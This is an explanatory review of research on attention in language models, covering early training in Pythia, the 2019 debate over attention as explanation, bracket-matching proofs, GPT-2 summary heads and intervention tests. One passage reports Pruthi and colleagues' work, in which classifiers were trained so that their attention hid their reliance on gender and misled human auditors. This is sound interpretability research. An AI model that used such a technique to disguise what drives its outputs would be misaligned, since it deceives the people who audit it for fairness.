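Even if a network's predictions matched such a model perfectly, the match would not show how the network produced them. A transformer can predict "Obama" after "Barack" through the residual path, an MLP, or a head that attends to the current token, and all three routes can give the same probability. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV illustrate the problem, since their predictions were highly correlated even though their internal workings are quite different.

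A model may still contain a circuit for predicting bigrams after its predictions move away from bigram statistics. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that these circuits remain in Pythia models throughout training, although they become less distinct. Other parts of the model presumably add to the circuits' output or override it.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give a token the same probability at two points in training for different reasons. They also found that some apparent early learning was not real. They examined 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the preceding four tokens but that the models seemed to have learned unusually early. For 89% of them, the models' predictions were best within the first 1,000 steps, then got much worse and fluctuated for the rest of training. Almost none of these tokens ever became much more probable than a random guess.

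### When attention begins to favor particular words

To find out when selection starts, researchers have to examine attention itself. Rivière and Trott (2025) did this for ambiguous nouns in Pythia models in *Start Making Sense(s)*. For example, the word before "lamb" shows that it means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for "lamb" in two such contexts, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

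Performance improved markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had almost reached its final score by step 2,000, only 1.4% of the way through training. Over the same period, some attention heads began to attend from the noun to the word that clarified it. By the end of training, one head in the smallest model gave that word an average attention weight of 0.76.

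Much of this attention depended on position. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun, while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clarifying word wherever it was, and some did so whether it was a noun or a verb.

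The researchers then set the query-key matrices of chosen heads to zero, so the heads could no longer favor words by their content but could still pass information between positions. In the smallest model, changing the two heads described above reduced performance more than changing two other heads in the same layer. The difference was about a fifth of normal performance and first appeared at about step 1,000. In the larger model, changing six heads had a tiny effect, perhaps because many of its other 378 heads do similar work.

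In Pythia models, loss on unigram and bigram text reached its lowest point several hundred steps before these heads developed. This fits the order that Im and colleagues derived, in which associations form before selective attention. But these heads perform only one kind of selection, and other heads may have become selective sooner.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured the attention each token in a passage received, averaged over all heads and positions, then removed the effect of the token's place in the passage. In fully trained models from different developers, largely the same tokens receive the most attention. To find when Pythia-410M develops this pattern, the researchers compared the attention profiles of 28 of its checkpoints with the average profile of four other trained models.

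Agreement stayed near zero until Pythia's loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, the loss of a bigram model on the same passages. It then rose quickly and by step 8,000 had nearly reached its final value of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the model acquires the shared profile only once it predicts better than bigram statistics allow.

The threshold of 2.51 bits per character is probably less meaningful than it looks, because the bigram model behind it was fitted to only 440 passages. The bigram counts that Belrose and colleagues took from the whole Pile give a lower figure of 2.04 bits per byte, and a byte is about one character in English. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the passages differ, but Pythia may still have been learning bigrams when its loss passed 2.51. The experiment also covered only one model, one training run and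 60 short passages.

Pythia's early attention could have been selective despite the near-zero agreement, because it may have focused on different tokens from those that trained models favor. The shared profile also appears in Mamba models, which don't use attention. The researchers measured how strongly each input token influenced these models' output. The results agreed with the transformers' attention profile almost as well as the same measurement on a transformer did (0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50). The profile seems to depend largely on which tokens are useful for prediction, whatever mechanism retrieves them.

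### From co-occurrence to retrieval

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked in the same models both an association and the attention heads that retrieve it. They used transcripts of conversations with children that include descriptions of the scene. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions and one for speech, so a model had to learn from the text that "book" in a description is associated with "book" in speech.

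The test prompts described a scene and then gave the start of a spoken sentence, such as "I love this". The researchers measured how much a matching description helped the model predict the spoken word:

$$G = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{description mentions a book})}{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{description mentions something else})}$$

They did this for 100 nouns, with ten prompts for each. For each noun, they also counted the 512-token blocks of training text that contained both versions, and tested how well these counts predicted which nouns had the largest *G*.

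In the transformers, the counts soon became good predictors and then got worse, while *G* kept rising. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, showed the same pattern, and so did a transformer that received images instead of written descriptions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on co-occurrence at first and on something more complex later. In LSTMs without attention, the counts became steadily better predictors, but *G* stayed small.

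The counts ignore word order and cover a long stretch of text, so this is closer to a test of bag-of-words learning than the n-gram comparisons are. But common nouns have higher counts and models learn common words sooner, so part of the early relationship may reflect word frequency. The later decline could also happen without a change of mechanism, if the models had learned the common nouns almost as well as they could and were still improving on the rarer ones.

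The attention heads provide separate evidence of a change. The researchers looked for heads that carried information from the noun in the description to the position just before the spoken noun. They called these aggregate heads and measured the effect of setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the results for a 12-layer transformer. Surprisal is the loss on a single word, so lower is better.

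| Training step | Average number of aggregate heads | Surprisal, whole model | Without aggregate heads | Without the same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Between steps 500 and 5,000, surprisal fell by almost 3, but removing the aggregate heads at step 5,000 raised it by only 0.13. Most of the early improvement therefore didn't depend on these heads, though much of it may have come from learning which words are common in speech rather than from using the description. At step 20,000, removing the heads raised surprisal by 0.85. Removing them discards all the information they passed on, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit would have remained if the heads had attended to every word equally.

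## What attention patterns can and cannot explain

Suppose a trained model continues "fish in the" with "pond", and one of its heads gives "fish" an attention weight of 0.8. Saying that the model predicts "pond" because it attends to "fish" combines three claims: that the information came from "fish", that it made "pond" more likely, and that the attention pattern is where the model stores the link between the two words. Attention weights are direct evidence only for the first claim, and they can mislead even about that.

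### Where the information came from

In a transformer's first layer, the vector at "fish" holds only that token's embedding and perhaps its position. A head that gives "fish" a weight of zero takes no information from it. In later layers, the vectors also hold information that earlier layers copied from other tokens. A head that attends to "in" may be taking information about "fish" that an earlier head moved there, and its attention pattern would not show this.

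Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measured how well attention identifies important words when such mixing is possible. They used LSTMs that read text in both directions and had a single attention layer. They estimated each word's importance in two ways, by how sensitive the prediction was to a small change in the word's input and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They then compared each estimate with the attention weights using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

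Jain and Wallace found that on IMDB film reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with the output's sensitivity to each word and at about 0.30 with the effect of deleting the word. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity rose to about 0.65. On 20 Newsgroups, it rose from about 0.1 to 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM mixing information between words. Jain and Wallace do not treat either sensitivity or the effect of deletion as a word's true importance, and they acknowledge that the many unimportant words in a text may lower the correlations.

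Even without mixing, a word's influence depends on its attention weight multiplied by what it contributes. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how far apart the two can be. They trained classifiers with an extra penalty of

$$-\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

where *A* is the total attention on a chosen set of words and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. In one task, the model had to label biographies as male or female, and the pronouns in the text determined the correct label. A simple model with attention directly over word embeddings normally gave the pronouns 99.2% of its attention. With the penalty, it gave them 0.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. Models that could not see the pronouns reached 72.6% at best, so the penalized model was clearly still using them.

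The pronouns' vectors would have to be about 120 times as large to contribute as much at 0.8% of the attention as at 99.2%. Pruthi and colleagues found that models tended to enlarge the vectors of the penalized words when the information had no other route. When an LSTM came before the attention layer, the information could also move to neighboring positions.

Ordinary language models have no such penalty, but their tokens also differ in how much they contribute per unit of attention. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten transformers with up to 32 billion parameters. The vectors of words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", tended to line up with the directions that a head's value and output weights amplify, so "Newton" would usually contribute more than "he" at the same attention weight.

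### What the information did

In the earlier example, "fish" had an attention weight of 0.8 and a contribution of 3 to the score of "pond", which gave "pond" a probability of 0.92. If the contribution were −3, the attention pattern would be the same, but the probability would be 0.08. The classifiers that Sun and Lu analyzed similarly attend strongly to both "wonderful" and "terrible", and only the polarity scores show which label each word favors.

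Researchers can measure the effect by moving the resulting vector into another prompt. Cho and colleagues gave a model a short sequence such as "Newton, he" and saved the vector it computed for "he". They then inserted it into other prompts that asked questions about "he" and measured how much the answers changed. A large change meant that the vector for "he" carried information from "Newton". In Llama 3.2-1B, nouns for people and animals changed the vector for "who" more than the vector for "which". The same method showed that male and female names mostly affected the matching pronoun. These tests measure the combined effect of attention and contributions, which an attention pattern alone cannot show.

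### Where the model stores the association

A model computes its attention weights afresh for every text, so the lasting link between "fish" and "pond" must be stored in the trained matrices. *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models* (Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024) derives how one training step changes the combined value and output weights of a one-layer transformer without MLPs. As in the earlier three-token example, each link changes in proportion to the attention weight. If "pond" comes next and attention is 0.8 on "fish" and 0.1 on "in", the step strengthens the link from "fish" to "pond" eight times as much as the link from "in" to "pond". Attention affects how fast each link grows, but the links are stored in the value and output weights and remain there when the head attends to something else.

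Singh and colleagues assume that heads in deeper models store associations in a similar way. They tested a method based on this assumption, which rotates the outputs of heads in selected layers without changing those layers' own attention weights. After they tuned the rotations on 6 to 20 examples per task, performance improved by an average of 24% without worked examples in the prompt and 11% with them. This shows that changing heads' outputs can change a model's behavior considerably, but it doesn't show where any particular association is stored.

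Other parts of the network can store associations too. Chen and colleagues found that the MLP often stores links between adjacent tokens. The memorization results of Dong and colleagues suggest that trained query-key weights can also help store associations, though the attention pattern on one text doesn't show which ones.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace's other argument, which caused more controversy than their correlations, was that if attention to a certain word explains a prediction, then attending to different words should change the prediction. Keeping the rest of a trained LSTM fixed, they shuffled its attention weights and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output.

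Jain and Wallace found that, for many texts, very different attention weights gave nearly the same prediction, and concluded that highlighting the most attended words can be misleading. For example, a model gave a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 1% probability of being positive. The original weights emphasized "waste", but the prediction was still 1% when they were replaced with weights that mainly emphasized "was". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this prediction by less than one percentage point. Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an important exception. When a record did indicate diabetes, a few telling words usually decided the prediction, and changing the attention changed the result.

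Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a classifier's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier chose a different label. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. The classifiers had five or ten possible labels, and some attended to whole sentences in their final layer. For one type of model tested on four datasets, neither change affected the label in 84% to 90% of texts.

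That result alone doesn't show that attention was wrong. A question about sports may contain several sentences that reveal its topic, so the model can do without any one of them. Serrano and Smith therefore deleted items one after another until the label changed. Deleting items in order of attention weight usually required fewer deletions than deleting them in random order. But in 10 of 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, an order based on gradients required fewer deletions than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy indicator of importance.

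Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free numbers and chosen them separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model combines them into a single probability, so many sets of weights can give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test requires a whole model that has learned to attend differently.

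They trained such models, called adversaries, to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They also trained LSTMs with uniform attention to see whether each task needed selective attention. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word on its own. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this classifier too. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

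| Dataset | LSTM, ordinary attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple classifier, uniform attention | Simple classifier, ordinary LSTM's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

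Uniform attention reduced the LSTM's score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these datasets from their later tests because, they argued, attention doesn't explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need it.

The ordinary LSTM's attention weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that attention usually settles on words the model has already learned to associate with the output. But the adversaries suggest that attention weights may not show which words matter to an individual prediction. On IMDB, the adversary did as well as the original, scoring 0.905, though its attention was very different. The simple classifier did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform attention. An LSTM can evidently attend to uninformative words and still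 make good predictions, because its states carry information from other words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the disagreement depends partly on what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Several explanations can be plausible at once, so an alternative doesn't refute the original. They accept that the alternatives are a serious problem if the aim is faithfulness.

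Pruthi and colleagues showed that a plausible attention pattern is not enough to check whether a model is fair. They trained classifiers to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using biographies in which gender was a strong clue. Manipulating one classifier reduced its attention to gendered words from 51.4% to 1.3%, while its accuracy stayed at about 96%. People who saw the words highlighted by manipulated models' attention tended to believe that the models ignored gender, although the models relied on it heavily.

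These results come mostly from classifiers with a single attention layer, many of them LSTMs, and they don't transfer directly to current language models. The alternative attention patterns that are possible also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the adversarial method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention patterns, so two-way classification may be unusually easy to manipulate.

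Recently, researchers have mostly looked for better ways to analyze attention than reading attention scores. Cho and colleagues still cite the 2019 papers as reasons to doubt conclusions drawn from those scores, and they examine the directions in each head's weight matrices instead. In 2025, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described training a separate network to reproduce what an attention layer does to a whole text. They lacked a clear numerical measure for comparing versions of their approach, so they turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem.

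### Matching brackets with uniform attention

The alternative patterns in the 2019 dispute came from models that researchers had manipulated or trained to attend differently. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can continue sequences of nested brackets perfectly with many different attention patterns, and found that ordinary training produces a variety of them. After "[()", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The usual method keeps a list of open brackets and removes each one when its partner appears. A head that followed this method would attend to the most recent bracket still open.

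The proof concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer computes each bracket's type and nesting depth. With uniform attention in the second layer, the model can find the open bracket if matching brackets make opposite contributions. In "[()", suppose "[" contributes the vector *A*, "(" contributes *B*, and ")" contributes −*B*. The average is *A*/3. Layer normalization removes the effect of the factor 1/3, and the MLP can then identify "[" as the open bracket. (This example omits a start symbol that the model also needs.) All three brackets receive equal attention, although only "[" determines the answer.

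More generally, Wen and colleagues proved that the contributions of every matching pair must cancel:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here *s* is the attention score that a bracket receives from the current position, and *v* is its contribution after centering. The contributions do not depend on which bracket is attending, so the difference between the two scores must not depend on it either. Apart from this condition, the scores can vary freely. Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all the differences are zero.

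The condition is necessary because if a matched pair of brackets leaves even a small remainder, the model will make mistakes on long enough inputs. Inserting the same pair thousands of times doesn't change which earlier bracket is still open, but the remainders add up and eventually overwhelm that bracket's contribution.

Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can generate these sequences with uniform attention in both layers and no position information, apart from the rule against looking ahead. The transformer needs a start symbol, because it couldn't otherwise distinguish a sequence from the same sequence repeated twice. In their experiments, models with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

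They then trained ordinary two-layer models on sequences with two bracket types, up to four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 brackets. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most of their attention patterns did not follow the open brackets. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test sequence was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. Giving the models a fixed first layer reduced the difference to 0.24, so limiting what earlier layers can do may make attention much more consistent.

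A related proof shows that two transformers that behave differently can share an identical weight matrix, so you can't tell what either model does by examining that matrix alone. The proof shows that a model need not attend most to the token that determines its answer. It doesn't show that informative patterns are rare in language models, and natural language requires much more than bracket matching.

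### Heads that summarize the text

Some heads in language models seem to do useful work, but their attention patterns reveal very little. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in its first layer. Three attend mainly to the previous five tokens, and two attend to earlier copies of the current token. Six others spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that fade with distance. A head that spread its attention evenly over 50 tokens would give each one only 2%, so its pattern would look much the same whatever the text was about.

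To work out what these six heads compute, it helps to separate position from content. For a given current token, such as "the", the attention weight on token $x_i$ is approximately

$$a_i = \frac{q_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_j q_j\, f(x_j)}$$

where $q_i$ depends only on position, with all the $q_i$ summing to one, and $f(x_i)$ depends only on which token is there. Weights computed this way typically differ from the true ones by about 5% of the total attention.

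The denominator depends on the whole text, which would normally make a head hard to analyze from its weights alone. But for these heads, it averages over so many tokens that it stays fairly stable. If the tokens were independent, the denominator's variance would be $\sum_j q_j^2$ times the variance of *f*. With equal attention to 50 tokens, this sum is 1/50. We can therefore measure a typical value of the denominator on one ordinary text and use it in place of the true value on others.

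With the denominator fixed, each token in the vocabulary has one vector for what it adds through all six heads. The heads' combined output is approximately a running average of these vectors, with more weight on recent tokens. This is close to a bag-of-words summary, although some heads weight certain words more heavily. For example, one head gives more weight to keywords and another to common words such as "the".

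The MLP in the same layer can then use the summary as input. It has 3,072 neurons, each responding to a particular direction in the incoming vector. Multiplying a token's vector by a neuron's input weights gives how much that token raises or lowers the neuron's activity. About 100 neurons respond strongly to at least one token through these heads. "Favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC" raise the activity of neuron 704, while "color", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron appears to detect British and Commonwealth English by adding up small contributions from many tokens.

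These token contributions also predict how a neuron will respond to new text. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious writing, the predictions followed the rise and fall of its activity and were usually right about whether it was active. They were less accurate at individual positions, with errors of about 0.5 in either direction. The main source of error may be the assumption that the current token is always "the". The test covers only first-layer neurons, so it doesn't show how much GPT-2's final predictions rely on the summary.

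In these heads, the information about a text's subject is in the contributions. A reader who looked for the most attended word would miss it, because no single word determines the result.

### When predictions depend on where a head attends

Induction heads are different because they copy whatever token they attend to. If an induction head at a later "Mira" gives "Tolvane" a weight of 0.8, the attention pattern largely determines the prediction. When Dong and colleagues replaced this kind of selection with fixed random mixing, their model failed at retrieval.

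Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how much trained language models depend on attention that responds to the particular text. For every pair of common tokens, such as "the" and "fish", they measured the average attention that a head at "the" gives to "fish" in texts that contain it. They call this average *W*. In a new text where each token appears once, the replacement attention weight is

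$$\hat a_{\text{the, fish}} = \frac{W_{\text{the, fish}}}{\sum_{t\,\text{in the text}} W_{\text{the, }t}}$$

They also replaced each token's contribution with its average over many texts. This removes the effect of word order without making attention uniform. A head that usually attends more to "fish" than to "in" still does, but having "Mira" before "Tolvane" no longer affects how much it attends to "Tolvane".

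This replacement covered every head of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints each. It applied to positions where the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which make up about 65% of the text.

| Training period | Effect of replacing attention with its average |
|---|---|
| Up to about step 100 | Loss changes by only a few thousandths, although training has already reduced it by more than 3 |
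| From about step 128 | The replacement starts to raise the loss |
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form | The increase grows sharply |
| Rest of training | The increase continues to grow |

The loss began to rise at the same point in all three models, though their sizes differed greatly. At the end of training, the larger models had a lower loss than the smaller ones when they ran normally, but all three had similar losses with averaged attention. Most of the larger models' advantage therefore depended on processing that responds to the context. Averaging attention changes both the attention weights and the contributions, so the increase in loss can't show how much selection matters on its own.

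The same measurements help fill a gap in the evidence on early training. After adjusting for how often each token occurs, a head's average attention to different tokens varied by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, but more than 20 by the end. The average patterns hardly changed until step 128. So in ordinary Pythia training, the first large improvement in prediction happened while attention was still close to its random starting pattern, as we would expect from the theory of Im and colleagues.

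The result shows that early predictions did not depend on attention responding to the particular text. It doesn't show that they used a bag-of-words average, or that the heads had already learned to link "fish" with "pond". The replacement left the residual path and the MLPs in place, and these can learn word frequencies and bigrams without attention. If the heads contributed nothing useful at step 100, replacing their output would also not have made the predictions worse.

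Removing particular heads gives more specific evidence. When Wu, Ma and colleagues removed the heads that carried information from a described noun, their model became clearly worse at predicting the spoken noun. But this test doesn't separate selection from content either.

### Testing whether a model says "pond" because it attends to "fish"

Researchers can test the claim about "fish" and "pond" by intervening separately on the attention pattern, the contribution of "fish" and the MLPs. The best first step is to replace "fish" with "bread" in the text and measure how far the score of "pond" falls relative to that of "oven". If it doesn't fall, the prediction probably doesn't depend on "fish" alone. Other words, such as "water" and "net", may be enough to produce it, which is the same kind of redundancy that Serrano and Smith found.

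Suppose the text has 100 tokens and the model gives "pond" a probability of 0.92. The invented figures below show how that probability might change under different explanations.

| How the model predicts "pond" | Uniform attention in the head | Contribution of "fish" set to zero | Later MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head selects "fish" and raises "pond" directly | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| The head selects "fish", and an MLP turns this into "pond" | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
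| The head averages the text, and an MLP reads the average | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The head selects "fish", but another head is sufficient | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Replacing the head's attention pattern with an average tests whether the prediction depends on how the head distributes its attention. If "pond" becomes much less likely, it does. If the probability of "pond" stays the same, the head's selectivity is unnecessary for this prediction, at least while the rest of the model is intact. Other heads may be able to supply the same information, so replacing several heads together is a useful next test.

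A head that always attends two tokens back will still attend to "fish" when researchers use its average pattern by position. The averages of Adler and colleagues would also preserve a strong preference for "fish" if the head has that preference in most texts. Uniform attention removes both the positional pattern and the preference, but it can cause other damage. Adler and colleagues note that trained heads often put surplus attention on an uninformative token, usually the first one. Uniform attention may make such a head add information that it normally leaves out. Researchers can check for general damage to the model by measuring its loss on unrelated texts.

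One test keeps the attention pattern but replaces the contribution of "fish" with zero or with that of "bread" from a matching text. If "pond" becomes less likely, the model uses what the head takes from that position. If nothing changes, the large attention weight was not necessary for the prediction. Using "bread" keeps the contribution at a realistic size, but it can also make "oven" more likely.

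In later layers, the vector at "fish" may also contain information from neighboring words, so the test doesn't necessarily isolate the word itself. A common shortcut estimates the head's effect on "pond" by multiplying the head's contribution by the output matrix, without running the changed model. This can be quite inaccurate because layer normalization rescales the vector before the model computes the final scores. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 Small, the shortcut differed from heads' measured direct effects by about 50% on average.

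If "pond" remains likely after the MLP's contribution is removed, the head can support the prediction without it. If "pond" becomes less likely, the MLP may be turning information about "fish" into a prediction, or it may be predicting "pond" by a separate route. The probability can also rise. When Chen and colleagues removed an MLP from their small model, the correct partner became more likely because the MLP had been raising the probability of a generic token.

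Removing an earlier MLP can also mislead, because the head may depend on what that MLP adds to the vector at "fish". Researchers can check this by holding the head's output at its original value while removing the MLP. If "pond" then stays likely, the MLP mattered through its effect on the head. If "pond" still becomes less likely, the MLP also affects the prediction without going through that head.
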